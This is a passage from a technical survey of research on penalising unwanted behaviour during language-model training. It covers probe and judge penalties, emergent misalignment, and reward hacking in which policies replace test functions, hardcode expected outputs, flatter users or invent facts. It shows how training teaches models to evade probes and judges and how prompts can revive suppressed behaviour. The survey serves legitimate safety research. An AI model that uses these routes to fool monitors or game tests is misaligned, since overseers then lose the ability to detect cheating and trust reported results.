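$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}(h),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $h$ is the average activation at layer 20, and $p_{\text{probe}}$ is the probe's estimate that the text is toxic. The original model gave toxic responses to 22% of test prompts. Fine-tuning raised this to 38% without the penalty and 35% with it. The test had 100 prompts and the researchers ran it once, so a difference of three responses could easily be chance. In a separate search, increasing $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000 brought no steady improvement. The penalty hardly affected the model's ability to predict text.

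The same probe worked better for choosing training data. Wehner and Fritz had the original model write five responses to each prompt, used the probe to pick the least and most toxic of them, and trained on these pairs with DPO. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, though using a text classifier instead of the probe reduced it to 11%. No gradient passed through the probe, and its AUROC stayed at 0.977.

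Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose which internal features to penalise by testing how they affected behaviour. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow bad habit, such as giving wrong financial advice, also starts to misbehave on unrelated topics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Among the features that fine-tuning had strengthened or weakened, they kept those for which adding the change to the original model caused misalignment and reversing it in the misaligned model reduced misalignment.

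This left 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Write $a_k$ for the current activation of feature $k$ and $a_k^0$ for its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The penalty, averaged over tokens, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,a_k-a_k^0)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,a_k^0-a_k)^2\Big].$$

$K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. The penalty is one-sided. If a feature in $K^+$ had an activation of 2 in the original model, the penalty is 1 at an activation of 3 and 9 at an activation of 5, but zero at any activation below 2.

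Without the penalty, 40% of the finance model's answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. When the researchers also froze the layers above the penalised one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with little extra incoherence. The 20 features found with financial advice also worked in other subjects. Across six subjects, one setting cut misalignment by 93%, with 2.72 percentage points more incoherent answers and a 4.14% loss of performance on the training task. That task was to give bad advice or write insecure code, so the models still learned the narrow bad behaviour they were trained on.

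These results came from a single pass through the training data. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

The Safety-Direction Penalty of Zhu and colleagues addresses the models that stopped refusing after reasoning training. At each layer $\ell$, the researchers compared the original model's activations for refusing and complying replies to 520 harmful prompts. The difference between the averages gave a safety direction $\hat S_\ell$. They then penalised movement along it during fine-tuning:

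$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\gamma_s\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\big((h_\ell-h_\ell^0)\cdot\hat S_\ell\big)^2.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $M$ is the set of penalised layers, $\gamma_s$ is the penalty weight, and $h_\ell$ and $h_\ell^0$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models. Unlike the penalty in BLOCK-EM, this one also discourages movement in the safe direction.

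Reasoning training had raised the share of harmful requests that the 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled from 10.0% to 20.3%, and the share that the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled from 13.3% to 25.3%. With the penalty, the shares were 10.0% and 11.3%. Accuracy on 448 graduate-level science questions was 2.7 and 4.4 percentage points lower with the penalty than without it, but these differences are small enough to be partly chance. Scores on competition mathematics mostly stayed within the variation between runs.

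In the smaller model, penalising layers 20 to 26 almost stopped movement along the safety direction in those layers, but later layers still moved as far as they had without the penalty, and the model remained as unsafe as before. Refusals recovered only when the researchers extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32. They trained for three or four passes through the data, so the results are weak evidence about much longer training. Several other models, including a larger Qwen model, did not show the original problem clearly enough to test the penalty.

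### How a concept leaves a probe's view

A linear probe is a fixed weighted sum with a threshold, so it can fail even when the network still represents the concept. In the mildest failure, training lowers the scores of toxic and harmless texts by the same amount, so their order stays right and only the threshold is wrong. Wehner and Fritz think such a shift explains much of the lost accuracy in their fine-tuned model. It may also explain part of the drop to 0.57 on Countdown, because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. It cannot explain the harmfulness results, because AUROC depends only on the order.

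The concept can also move to a new direction. Suppose a hiring program learns to predict past decisions equal to $e+g$, where $e$ is experience and $g$ is gender, coded as 1 or −1. Training blocks the unit that encodes gender. The other unit outputs $e+ug$, with $u=0$ at first. Its squared error is $(1-u)^2$, which falls as $u$ rises towards 1, so gradient descent restores gender to the output. With a step size of 0.05, $u$ is 0.10 after one step and 0.90 after 22 steps. The blocked unit still contributes nothing, so a penalty on it stays at zero. Fel and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks.

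One remedy is to find the concept's direction again at intervals and penalise the new one. On the bird photographs, doing this every 50 steps raised the worst-case accuracy from about 85% to 95%. In a small artificial network, removing a refitted direction every ten steps or fewer left almost nothing that a linear probe could detect, but a nonlinear probe still recovered the concept almost perfectly. The network also still used the concept, reaching 80% accuracy on a task where 65% was the best possible without it.

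This can happen with a simple encoding. Let $c$ be the unwanted concept and $k$ an unrelated feature, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. One unit stores $k$ and another stores the product $ck$. Both units average zero whether $c$ is 1 or −1, and no weighted sum of them separates the two cases. But multiplying the units gives $ck^2=c$, and a later layer can compute an equivalent function. In the bird network, an erasure method removed nearly all linear information about the background at one layer. A nonlinear probe at that layer still had an AUROC above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

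Refitting probes of increasing power tells these cases apart.

| What happened to the concept | Original probe | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores shifted | Right order, wrong threshold | Works | Works |
| It moved to another direction | Often fails | Works | Works |
| It became a nonlinear code | Fails | Fails | Works |
| It left the layer | Fails | Fails | Fails |

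Even the last row does not prove that the concept has left the network, because it may persist in another layer or in a form too complex for the probe to detect. Refitting the probe also requires labelled examples. On Countdown, the trained agents hardly ever cheated, so these examples were transcripts from the original model. The test therefore could not show how the trained networks would encode a new way of cheating.

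Probes also cannot show whether the network uses what it encodes. To test this, researchers have to change the activations and watch the behaviour, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did when misalignment returned under longer training. They first repeated the long run with all the layers above the penalised one frozen. Misalignment still returned, so it did not require changes to those layers. Then, as the misaligned model wrote its answers, they replaced its activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model, and the misalignment disappeared.

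The misaligned behaviour therefore depended on information at the penalised layer, even though the penalty had constrained the 20 chosen features there. A new search of the same layer found other features that could also cause misalignment. When the researchers repeated the long run with these features added to the penalty, misalignment stayed lower throughout.

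## What happens when the penalty comes from a fallible detector?

A contact sensor can detect when a robot hits the ground, but no sensor can detect when a chatbot is flattering its user or when a program only appears to work. Developers therefore rely on a fallible detector for such behaviour, usually a probe or a second language model acting as judge. Training lowers the detector's score, but the policy can lower it either by staying out of the forbidden region or by entering it in ways the detector misses. In one set of coding experiments, two detectors were almost equally accurate before training, but one kept cheating rare while the policy learned to evade the other.

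### Three tasks with a flaw in the reward

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on three tasks whose rewards contained a flaw. No prompt or earlier fine-tuning encouraged the model to exploit the flaw, and it answered without written reasoning. They ran each setting ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

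Most of the experiments used programming problems. An answer earned 0.5 if it was valid code and 3 more if it passed the tests, but the model could replace the function that ran the tests with its own version. In the medical task, patients asked a question and suggested an answer, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, so it learned to be sycophantic. In the third task, the model wrote short biographies. The reward gave double weight to the number of facts, and the model learned to invent them.

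The experiments tested two realistic detectors, a probe and a judge. The probe read the policy's activations and was trained on unrelated examples, such as examples of deception for the coding task. The judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, which was given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the flaw. On the coding task, a flagged answer lost 3 points, as much as it could earn by passing the tests.

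All ten coding runs without a detector learned to cheat, and most runs with each detector did too. The researchers counted a run as cheating if cheating answers came to outnumber correct ones. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both groups did worse than models trained on a version of the task without the flaw.

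### Why random errors do less damage

Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors with random errors by flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels at random. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating and preserved performance at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy.

The average rewards explain part of this. When the detector is 90% accurate, a cheating answer earns 3.5 points but loses 3 of them nine times in ten, which leaves an average of 0.8. By the time cheating began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly. An honest attempt therefore averaged 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points, minus 0.3 for false alarms, or about 1.25, which was more than cheating earned even though most honest attempts failed.

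More generally, suppose that the detector flags a fraction $q$ of cheating answers and a fraction $f$ of honest ones, that honest attempts succeed with probability $s$, and that a flag costs $\lambda$. Cheating then earns less than honest work when

$$\lambda\,(q-f) > 3\,(1-s).$$

With $\lambda = 3$ and $s = 0.35$, the detection rate must exceed the false alarm rate by at least 65 percentage points. A random detector with 90% accuracy has a gap of 80 points, and one with 70% accuracy has a gap of 40 points. Before training, the judge flagged 67% of cheating answers and 3.5% of honest ones, a gap of 64 points. The probe flagged 51% and 10%, a gap of 41 points.

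On these figures, the judge should have worked much better than the random detector with 70% accuracy, but it did not, probably because a real detector makes the same mistakes repeatedly. Suppose there are ten equally common ways to cheat, and a detector always catches nine of them and never the tenth. At first, cheating earns 0.8 on average, the same as if the detector missed 10% of cheating at random. But the nine earn 0.5 each and the tenth earns 3.5, so training favours the tenth. Once the tenth makes up half of all cheating, the detector catches only half, and the average reward for cheating rises to 2. With random errors, every way of cheating earns 0.8 on average, so training doesn't favour any of them over the others.

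A detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty. Qwen3 235B and the more capable GLM 5.1 classified 85.7% and 85.2% of test answers correctly. But the policy solved 12.7% of problems after training with Qwen3 235B as judge and 19.4% after training with GLM 5.1. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though this comes from a comparison of only four. Letting the judge reason before answering improved Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

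### How detectors lose accuracy during training

A policy can evade a probe by writing text that the probe would have misjudged from the start, or by encoding the same text differently. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues ran the trained model's answers through both the trained model and the original model and compared the probe's scores. The difference, which they call representation drift, measures how far training changed the encoding. In every run with a probe penalty where cheating became common, the policy first shifted to text that the probe misjudged. The encoding changed only after cheating was common, so a test at the end of training would have shown both changes but not their order.

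The judge receives only text, so it can fail only in the first way. Its misses correlated with superficial features of the answers, and several of these features became more common during training. Each correlation was small, but 37 of the 70 tested were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43% on the trained policy's answers, and that of three judges the policy had never trained against fell by 30 to 34%. A second judge is therefore a weak safeguard if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

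Written reasoning is vulnerable in the same way. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalising an agent for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat made it cheat less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

Training a probe on the relevant kind of cheating helped. Wong and colleagues collected answers from three runs that had learned to cheat without a detector, trained a new probe on them and repeated the runs with the probe as a penalty. None of the repeated runs learned to cheat, and the encoding did not drift. The probe also suppressed cheating in the seven runs with a new data order, but its scores there drifted by −0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating a run to protect it would be too expensive for most developers. The drift in the new runs also means a probe can lose accuracy even while cheating stays rare.

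### Stronger penalties and their costs

A larger penalty deters more cheating, but it also rewards the policy more for lowering the detector's score by any means. Wong and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, the flagging threshold, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or proportional to the detector's score. They summarised each setting by the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 training steps.

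When this ratio was higher, fewer runs ended in cheating or collapse, with a correlation of −0.65. For probes, drift also grew, with a weaker correlation of −0.24. Weak penalties didn't reduce cheating. Even after the penalty, cheating earned more reward than not cheating, so the policy could gain from it without evading the detector.

Very strong penalties caused a different failure. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, the average penalty was nearly as large as the reward for a correct program, so the total reward barely depended on whether the program worked. In 40% of these runs, the model ended up producing useless answers that the probe didn't flag. The researchers counted this as circumvention because the answers lowered the probe's score without solving anything. Such collapses were rare overall, occurring in 12 of 670 runs.

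In one run with a low threshold, the policy never cheated. However, the probe wrongly flagged about 60% of its answers at the start, and training gradually lowered the scores it gave them. When the researchers tested the probe on cheating answers from other runs, it recognised 89% before training but only 48% afterwards. If this policy had started to cheat later, the probe would have missed about half of the cheating. The outputs alone gave no sign of this, so the researchers recommend measuring drift even when a penalty seems to have worked.

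### Dropping flagged runs instead of penalising them

Designers can also exclude flagged answers from the update. In the earlier GRPO example, the penalised edit to the tests had an advantage of −1.25. If training drops the edit instead, the two honest successes have advantages of 0.33 and the honest failure has −0.67. The edit has no advantage, so training neither rewards nor discourages it. An edit that the detector misses still receives the same reward as an honest success.

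In the coding task, dropping the answers that a probe flagged prevented drift completely. But some runs still learned to cheat, using answers that the probe had misjudged from the start. When a judge flagged the answers instead, dropping them worked no better than penalising them.

When Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to drop every cheating answer, four of the ten training runs still learned to cheat. They counted an answer as cheating only if it replaced the tests, passed its own version and failed the real one. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training with full reward, so replacing the tests became more common. This may also help explain why discarding cheating runs worked in only one of three attempts in Fel and colleagues' Countdown experiment. Wong and colleagues suggest that designers who drop cheating answers use a low threshold, so that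 the detector catches most attempts to cheat as well as most successes.

### Easier tasks

The inequality above suggests that raising $s$, the success rate of honest work, would also reduce cheating. At a success rate of 20%, the detector's detection rate must exceed its false alarm rate by more than 80 percentage points. At 49%, the gap needs to be only 51 points, which the judge achieved before training.

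Wong and colleagues compared training sets of equal size on which the model initially succeeded 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. Cheating was less common on easier problems, with or without a detector. Without one, 60% of runs on the easiest set learned to cheat, compared with 100% on the hardest. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps hardly changed the results, so using easier problems did more than delay cheating.

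When there is no detector, average reward can't explain the effect, because successful cheating always earns 3.5 and honest work never earns more. A likely explanation is how GRPO compares answers. Suppose that one of 16 answers to a problem cheats successfully. If three of the others succeed honestly, the cheating answer has a normalised advantage of 1.73. If eight succeed honestly, its advantage falls to 0.88, because it beats the average by less. Training then reinforces cheating about half as strongly when the model first discovers it, and gives the same credit to each of the eight honest solutions.

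Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar comparison on logic, code and arithmetic problems. The model can either bluff with an answer that earns $b$ without any check, or make an honest attempt that earns $r$ only if a checker accepts it. If a fraction $p$ of honest attempts succeeds, honesty earns more on average when $pr > b$. In seven conditions, no run that started above this threshold ended with the model bluffing almost every time. Some runs that started slightly below it also stayed honest, because practice raised $p$ before bluffing took over. When the researchers instead rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, every run below the threshold collapsed into bluffing.

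But too large a reward for the honest answer caused false bug reports. When $pr$ was three times $b$, two code models reported bugs in about half of the bug-free programs.

### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to their other two tasks. They lowered the detectors' thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and dropped answers that the probe flagged instead of penalising them. The table compares the results with training without a detector, in percentage points.

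| Task | Detector | Original settings | Improved settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Probe | No reduction in cheating | −22.4 |
| Medical advice | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In the medical task, both improved detectors reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the flaw. The probe reduced accuracy by 1.2 points, while the judge did not reduce it. But the probe used a very low threshold. In a separate test, it flagged 75% of sycophantic answers but also 48% of the others. The researchers also chose that threshold using examples from the task itself, which developers may not have for a flaw they don't know about.

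For biographies, the improved judge eliminated what the researchers had defined as cheating, but the results were still less accurate than those of a model trained with a reward that lacked the flaw. On average, the fact-checker could confirm 32% of the claims in each biography with the judge, compared with 11% without a detector and 49% with the better reward. The probe failed because the facts invented during training differed from those it had learned to recognise. It caught 68% of false claims in its own data but only about 30% of the cheating biographies.

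### Several detectors on the same coding task

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, obtained much better results with penalties. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with tests that it could read but not change, so it could cheat by writing the expected outputs into its program. The reward for a passing program was 1 minus $\lambda$ times a detector's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. Without a penalty, the model cheated in 82 to 91% of its passing programs, depending on the setting.

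The main detector is a probe that reads the model's activations while it writes. For comparison, the model is shown its finished program again and asked whether it answered truthfully, and a self-report probe reads the activations at its reply. Two further detectors use only the finished files. One measures 22 features of the code and tests, such as whether expected outputs appear in the program, and the other counts words. The table gives results on new problems with $\lambda = 10$. "Cheating" is the share of passing programs that cheat, and "honest" is the share of all attempts that pass honestly. The later results come from fewer runs.

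| Detector | Cheating, steps 20–120 | Honest, steps 20–120 | Cheating, steps 140–240 | Honest, steps 140–240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations while writing | 1.5% | 30.8% | 0.5% | 24.5% |
| Self-report probe, early labels | 3.8% | 26.7% | 1.6% | 17.4% |
| Self-report probe, completed labels | 3.9% | 32.8% | 1.1% | 29.3% |
| Code features | 2.5% | 34.8% | 1.2% | 33.3% |
| Word counts | 4.7% | 29.0% | 19.8% | 14.6% |

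The last two rows are the clearest evidence that an accurate detector may not be robust. Before training, on problems with read-only tests, the code features ranked a cheating program above an honest one for the same problem 97.3% of the time, and the word counts did so 96.7% of the time. By steps 121 to 240, the figures on the policy's own passing programs were 98% for the code features and 14% for the word counts. Cheating programs still contained the expected outputs, but no longer contained the words that the word-count detector had learned to associate with cheating. On this task, the code features also kept more honest work than any probe in the table, so access to activations was not essential.

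The self-report probe with early labels failed in another way. By step 360, policies trained with it passed only 2% of problems honestly, and 90% of their attempts contained no program. The probe gave honest programs an average score of about 0.2, which at $\lambda = 10$ meant an average penalty of about 2 points, twice the reward for passing. Only 2.9% of honest programs scored 0.5 or more, so an ordinary count of false alarms would have made the probe look reliable. When the researchers retrained the probe on a more complete set of labels, policies trained with it still passed 26% of problems honestly after longer training.

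Those added labels mostly covered failed attempts to cheat. Jiang and colleagues found that a detector can learn the wrong lesson if its examples of cheating are all successful ones. On problems with editable tests, such detectors ranked an attempt to cheat above an honest run between 13% and 65% of the time, compared with at least 96% for detectors trained on all attempts. The perfect labels of Wong and colleagues similarly left out answers that replaced the tests without needing to.

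With weaker penalties, cheating again earned more reward than failing. One version included problems with faulty tests, which no honest program could pass. When the penalty came from the writing-time probe, 30% of passing programs in that version cheated at $\lambda = 1$ and 81% at $\lambda = 0.5$, compared with 39% and 53% for the self-report probe. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the writing-time probe gave cheating programs an average score of 0.88, so they still earned a reward of 0.56, while failed programs earned about −0.08. The writing-time probe scored cheating higher than the self-report probe did, so it should have deterred more cheating, and the researchers could not explain why it deterred less at this weight.

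These results may be optimistic for ordinary training. The prompt told the model to pass the tests by any means and said it could print the expected outputs. Without that permission, the model cheated in only about 1% of attempts. Jiang and colleagues also trained their detectors on many thousands of examples of this behaviour, whereas developers often don't know in advance how a model will cheat.

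### Can a penalty change the encoding without a gradient through the probe?

Both studies used the probe's score as an ordinary reward, with no gradient through the probe. By the two-part gradient in the previous section, this reward directly favoured only a change of text. Wong and colleagues nevertheless found that the encoding changed. With the probe trained on unrelated examples, scores for the same text fell by 0.24 on average. The fall was largest at the layer the probe read and smaller at a nearby one, while earlier and later layers showed no such fall.

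Others disagree about the cause or the extent. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations drift during reinforcement learning with or without a penalty, and that the penalty itself encourages only text that evades the probe. Fel and colleagues at Goodfire found that their original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through it. Jiang and colleagues' writing-time probe also still ranked most of the policy's cheating programs above honest ones.

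The experiments with dropped answers are evidence that the penalty contributed to the drift that Wong and colleagues saw. Those runs used the same model, task and kind of probe, and in some of them the model learned to cheat, yet the encoding did not drift, so ordinary training and cheating are not enough to explain it. It is less clear how the penalty caused the drift. Updates that favour low-scoring answers change shared weights, so they may also lower the scores of other text, but Wong and colleagues did not test this.

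Differences in set-up may account for much of the disagreement:

- **Amount of training.** Wong and colleagues trained on about 102,000 coding answers per run, and Jiang and colleagues on at most 2,880 attempts. A slow drift would have had much less time to develop in the second case.
- **Tie to the original model.** Most runs by Jiang and colleagues penalised departure from the original model 100 times as heavily. They also tried a much weaker tie, and cheating stayed below 3%, but they did not report drift for those runs.
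- **Training data for the probe.** Jiang and colleagues used examples of the same model cheating on the same kind of task. Wong and colleagues mostly used unrelated examples, though their task-specific probe also drifted when the data order changed.
- **Origin of the cheating.** It emerged without encouragement in the experiments of Wong and colleagues. Other studies have used prompts, fine-tuning or a penalty on long programs to bring it about.

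The studies also measure different things. Jiang and colleagues measured the probe's ranking, which a uniform fall in scores leaves unchanged, even though such a fall counts as drift. Fel and colleagues found a modest loss of accuracy on text from the original model, so "largely reliable" may describe a smaller version of the change that Wong and colleagues found.

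## What can a language model still produce afterwards?

Even if a penalty makes a language model's harmful answers rare on ordinary prompts, they may still be common on other prompts, and users choose what to type. In one mathematical model, a few sentences of suitable text can bring back a behaviour that training made extremely rare. Experiments on real models also show that prompts can make unlikely outputs likely, but nobody has yet mapped everything a large model can produce.

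### Prompts as control inputs

Bhargava and colleagues treat a language model as a controlled system. At each step, either the user or the model adds a token to the text. An output $y$ is reachable from a starting text $x_0$ if some prompt makes the model produce it. With a limit of $k$ prompt tokens, the reachable set is

$$R^k(x_0)=\{\,y:\text{some prompt of at most } k \text{ tokens leads from } x_0 \text{ to } y\,\}.$$

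The definition excludes the trivial case in which the user types $y$. It also assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token, so each prompt produces exactly one output.

For the small controllers described earlier, designers could compute a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state. A language model has too many possible inputs to try them all. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are about $10^{48}$ possible ten-token prompts.

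### Why the probability never reaches zero

Most chatbots sample each token from the softmax probabilities instead of decoding greedily. The exponentials in the softmax are positive for any finite logit, so every token has a positive probability after any text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too.

A penalty can lower a token's logit, but it can't make the token's probability zero. Lowering the logit by 10 while the others stay fixed divides the token's odds by about 22,000, and lowering it by another 10 does so again.

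After training, developers can set small probabilities to zero by letting the model choose only among its most likely tokens. This excludes a token only when it ranks low, and a different prompt may raise its rank.

Under unrestricted sampling, every output is reachable in the strict sense, including many that nobody will ever see. A more useful question is how probable an output can become over many attempts or after a well-chosen prompt.

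Even a small chance of entering the forbidden region at each step can become a large one over many steps. If a system enters the region with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent steps, the chance of at least one entry is $1-(1-p)^n$. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance is 9.5% over 1,000 steps, 63% over 10,000 and 99.995% over 100,000. Keeping it below 1% over 10,000 steps requires a rate of about 1 in a million.

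Real steps are rarely independent. Suppose instead that one task in 10,000 leads to an entry at every step and the other tasks never do. The average rate per step is the same, but a run of 10,000 steps on a random task has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an entry. This clustering helps a user who picks tasks at random, but someone who picks the bad task gets an entry at every step.

### How a prompt can strengthen a rare behaviour

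Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, analyse what happens when someone chooses the prompt. Their framework, Behaviour Expectation Bounds, gives each sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. It then sets limits on the model's average score after a prompt. They write the probability that the model assigns to any text as a mixture:

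$$P(\text{text})=\alpha\,P_-(\text{text})+(1-\alpha)\,P_+(\text{text}).$$

$P_-$ is an undesired component that behaves badly on average, and $P_+$ is everything else. They are like two authors, a bad one who writes a fraction $\alpha$ of all texts and a good one who writes the rest. Penalty training makes $\alpha$ small.

A prompt is evidence about which author is at work, and the model continues the text accordingly. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the undesired component after a prompt are

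$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(\text{prompt})}{P_+(\text{prompt})}.$$

Training fixes the first factor, but the second depends on the prompt. If the prompt is much more typical of the bad author, the undesired component gains weight even though the network's parameters don't change.

Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence typical of the undesired component multiplies the odds by at least $e^\beta$ on average, where $\beta$ measures how easy the two components are to tell apart. The table shows the weight of the undesired component when $\beta=1$ and each sentence multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7.

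| Sentences in the prompt | Starting weight 1 in 10,000 | Starting weight 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.00002% |
| 6 | 3.9% | 0.0004% |
| 9 | 45% | 0.008% |
| 12 | 94% | 0.16% |
| 15 | 99.7% | 3.2% |
| 18 | 99.98% | 40% |
| 21 | 99.999% | 93% |

The weight reaches one half after about 9 sentences in the first case and about 18 in the second, so making the component 10,000 times rarer only doubles the length of the prompt. In general, the required length grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, and each tenfold reduction in $\alpha$ adds $2.3/\beta$ sentences.

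The main theorem goes further than one half. If the undesired component scores at most $\gamma$ on average after any prompt, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, and its length is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\Big).$$

With $\beta=1$, $\alpha=1/10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem shows that a prompt of about 13 sentences is sufficient, but shorter prompts may also work.

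Other protections lengthen the prompt needed to produce bad behaviour but don't prevent it. If the developer puts a fixed text that encourages good behaviour before every conversation, the required length grows in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies become evidence for the good component, so the user has to supply more text to outweigh them. Generating $n$ answers and showing only the best adds only $(\ln n)/\beta$ sentences, or 4.6 for 100 answers when $\beta=1$, because the best of 100 answers is still bad once almost all of them are.

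Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for Llama models and two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They put $\ln(1/\alpha)$ between 18 and 30, or a weight between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion. But they put $\beta$ between 5 and 20, so each sentence would multiply the odds by at least 148. In a test on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the model's predictions approached those of the undesired component after about three sentences. A default text encouraging good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence.

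These estimates are rough because nobody can extract the components from a real model, so the researchers used a second copy of the model, fine-tuned to show the undesired behaviour, as a stand-in. The results also may not apply to dangerous technical help, because both behaviours concern tone or opinion.

Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may partly undermine itself by shortening the prompt needed to elicit an unwanted behaviour. The estimated $\beta$ was five times larger for the chat version of Llama 2, which had been through safety training, than for the original. Suppose that training reduces the weight of a behaviour from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million but raises $\beta$ from 1 to 5. The prompt needed to reach even odds then shrinks from 4.6 sentences to 3.7, although the behaviour is a million times rarer on ordinary prompts.

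### Do the assumptions hold?

Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, so the mixture alone assumes little. The stronger assumption is that the two parts stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence adds evidence for one part over the other.

The fact that a softmax never assigns zero probability doesn't prove that prompts can bring a behaviour back. A model could insert a rude sentence with probability 1 in 10,000 whatever came before, and rude text in the prompt would not raise that rate. Such a model has no rude component that a prompt could strengthen and that would then keep producing rude text.

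Each new sentence could also add less evidence as the prompt gets longer. If the first sentence added 1 to the logarithm of the odds, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, a component of weight 1 in 10,000 would need about 5,600 sentences to reach a weight of one half, and one of weight 1 in 100 million would need about 56 million. If the $n$th sentence added only $1/n^2$, the total would never exceed 1.65, so even an endless prompt would multiply the odds by only about 5.

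Real language models adapt to the style and content of their context, which makes the assumption plausible for broad traits such as rudeness. The earlier toxicity experiments, in which the neurons that promote toxic text remained after training, also suggest that a penalty seldom reduces $\alpha$ to zero. The argument is weaker for specific knowledge. If a network never learned a recipe, no component contains it, and a prompt that strengthens a malicious tone will not supply it.

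The theorem also allows prompts of any length, but every real model has a limit. When $\beta=1$, a limit of ten sentences would keep a component of weight 1 in 100 million to about 0.02%. When $\beta=5$, four sentences would raise it above one half. Wolf and colleagues suggest that length limits could protect a model in theory, but by their estimates the limit would have to be very short.

A third assumption is that nothing outside the model blocks its answers. The closest case in the paper is choosing the best of $n$ answers, which always shows one of them, whereas a separate filter can withhold them all. If the filter recognised every harmful answer, the combined system could not deliver one. A filter that can miss harmful answers gives no such guarantee.

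The theorem covers only the next sentence. A model that writes one bad sentence may return to good behaviour in the following one, so harm that requires a long, coherent answer would need a separate analysis.

### What prompts can reach in real models

Bhargava and colleagues measured reachability in Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took short excerpts from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen next token the model's most likely output. The token that actually came next in the article was reachable at least 97% of the time, and each of the model's 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time.

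They then chose target tokens spread evenly from the most to the least likely. For Falcon-7b, the search reached 46% of them, and the unlikely tokens it reached needed prompts about as long as the likely ones did. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that a low likelihood can't guarantee that a token is unreachable. This matters for penalties because a penalty lowers likelihood on ordinary prompts.

The figures are lower bounds, because failing to find a prompt that produces a token doesn't prove that none exists. Some of the other 54% may therefore be reachable too. The experiments also covered only single tokens, whereas a harmful answer may need hundreds of tokens in the right order.

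Proving that an output is unreachable requires an upper bound on the reachable set. Bhargava and colleagues derive one for a single attention layer. The fixed text pulls the layer's output in some direction, and each prompt token can counteract only a limited amount of that pull. If the pull away from a target exceeds $k\gamma$, no prompt of $k$ tokens can reach the target, where $\gamma$ here depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the allowed size of the token vectors. This threshold grows in proportion to $k$, so the bound excludes less as prompts get longer. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) pairs the two results as a lower bound from prompts and an upper bound from theory. The upper bound does not extend to a whole large model, which stacks many attention layers with other components between them.

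More general theory does not settle the question either. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) summarises a proof by Soatto and colleagues that, under idealised assumptions, a language model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with negligible probability. Bhargava and colleagues object that the proof considers only meaningful sentences and leaves out gibberish prompts. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) examines when every possible output of a network has some input that produces it. The answer can depend on the weights. For example, an attention layer whose value weights are all zero outputs only zeros. Training could therefore exclude outputs in principle, but the penalty's formula does not require it to find weights that do so.

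### When models are hard to control

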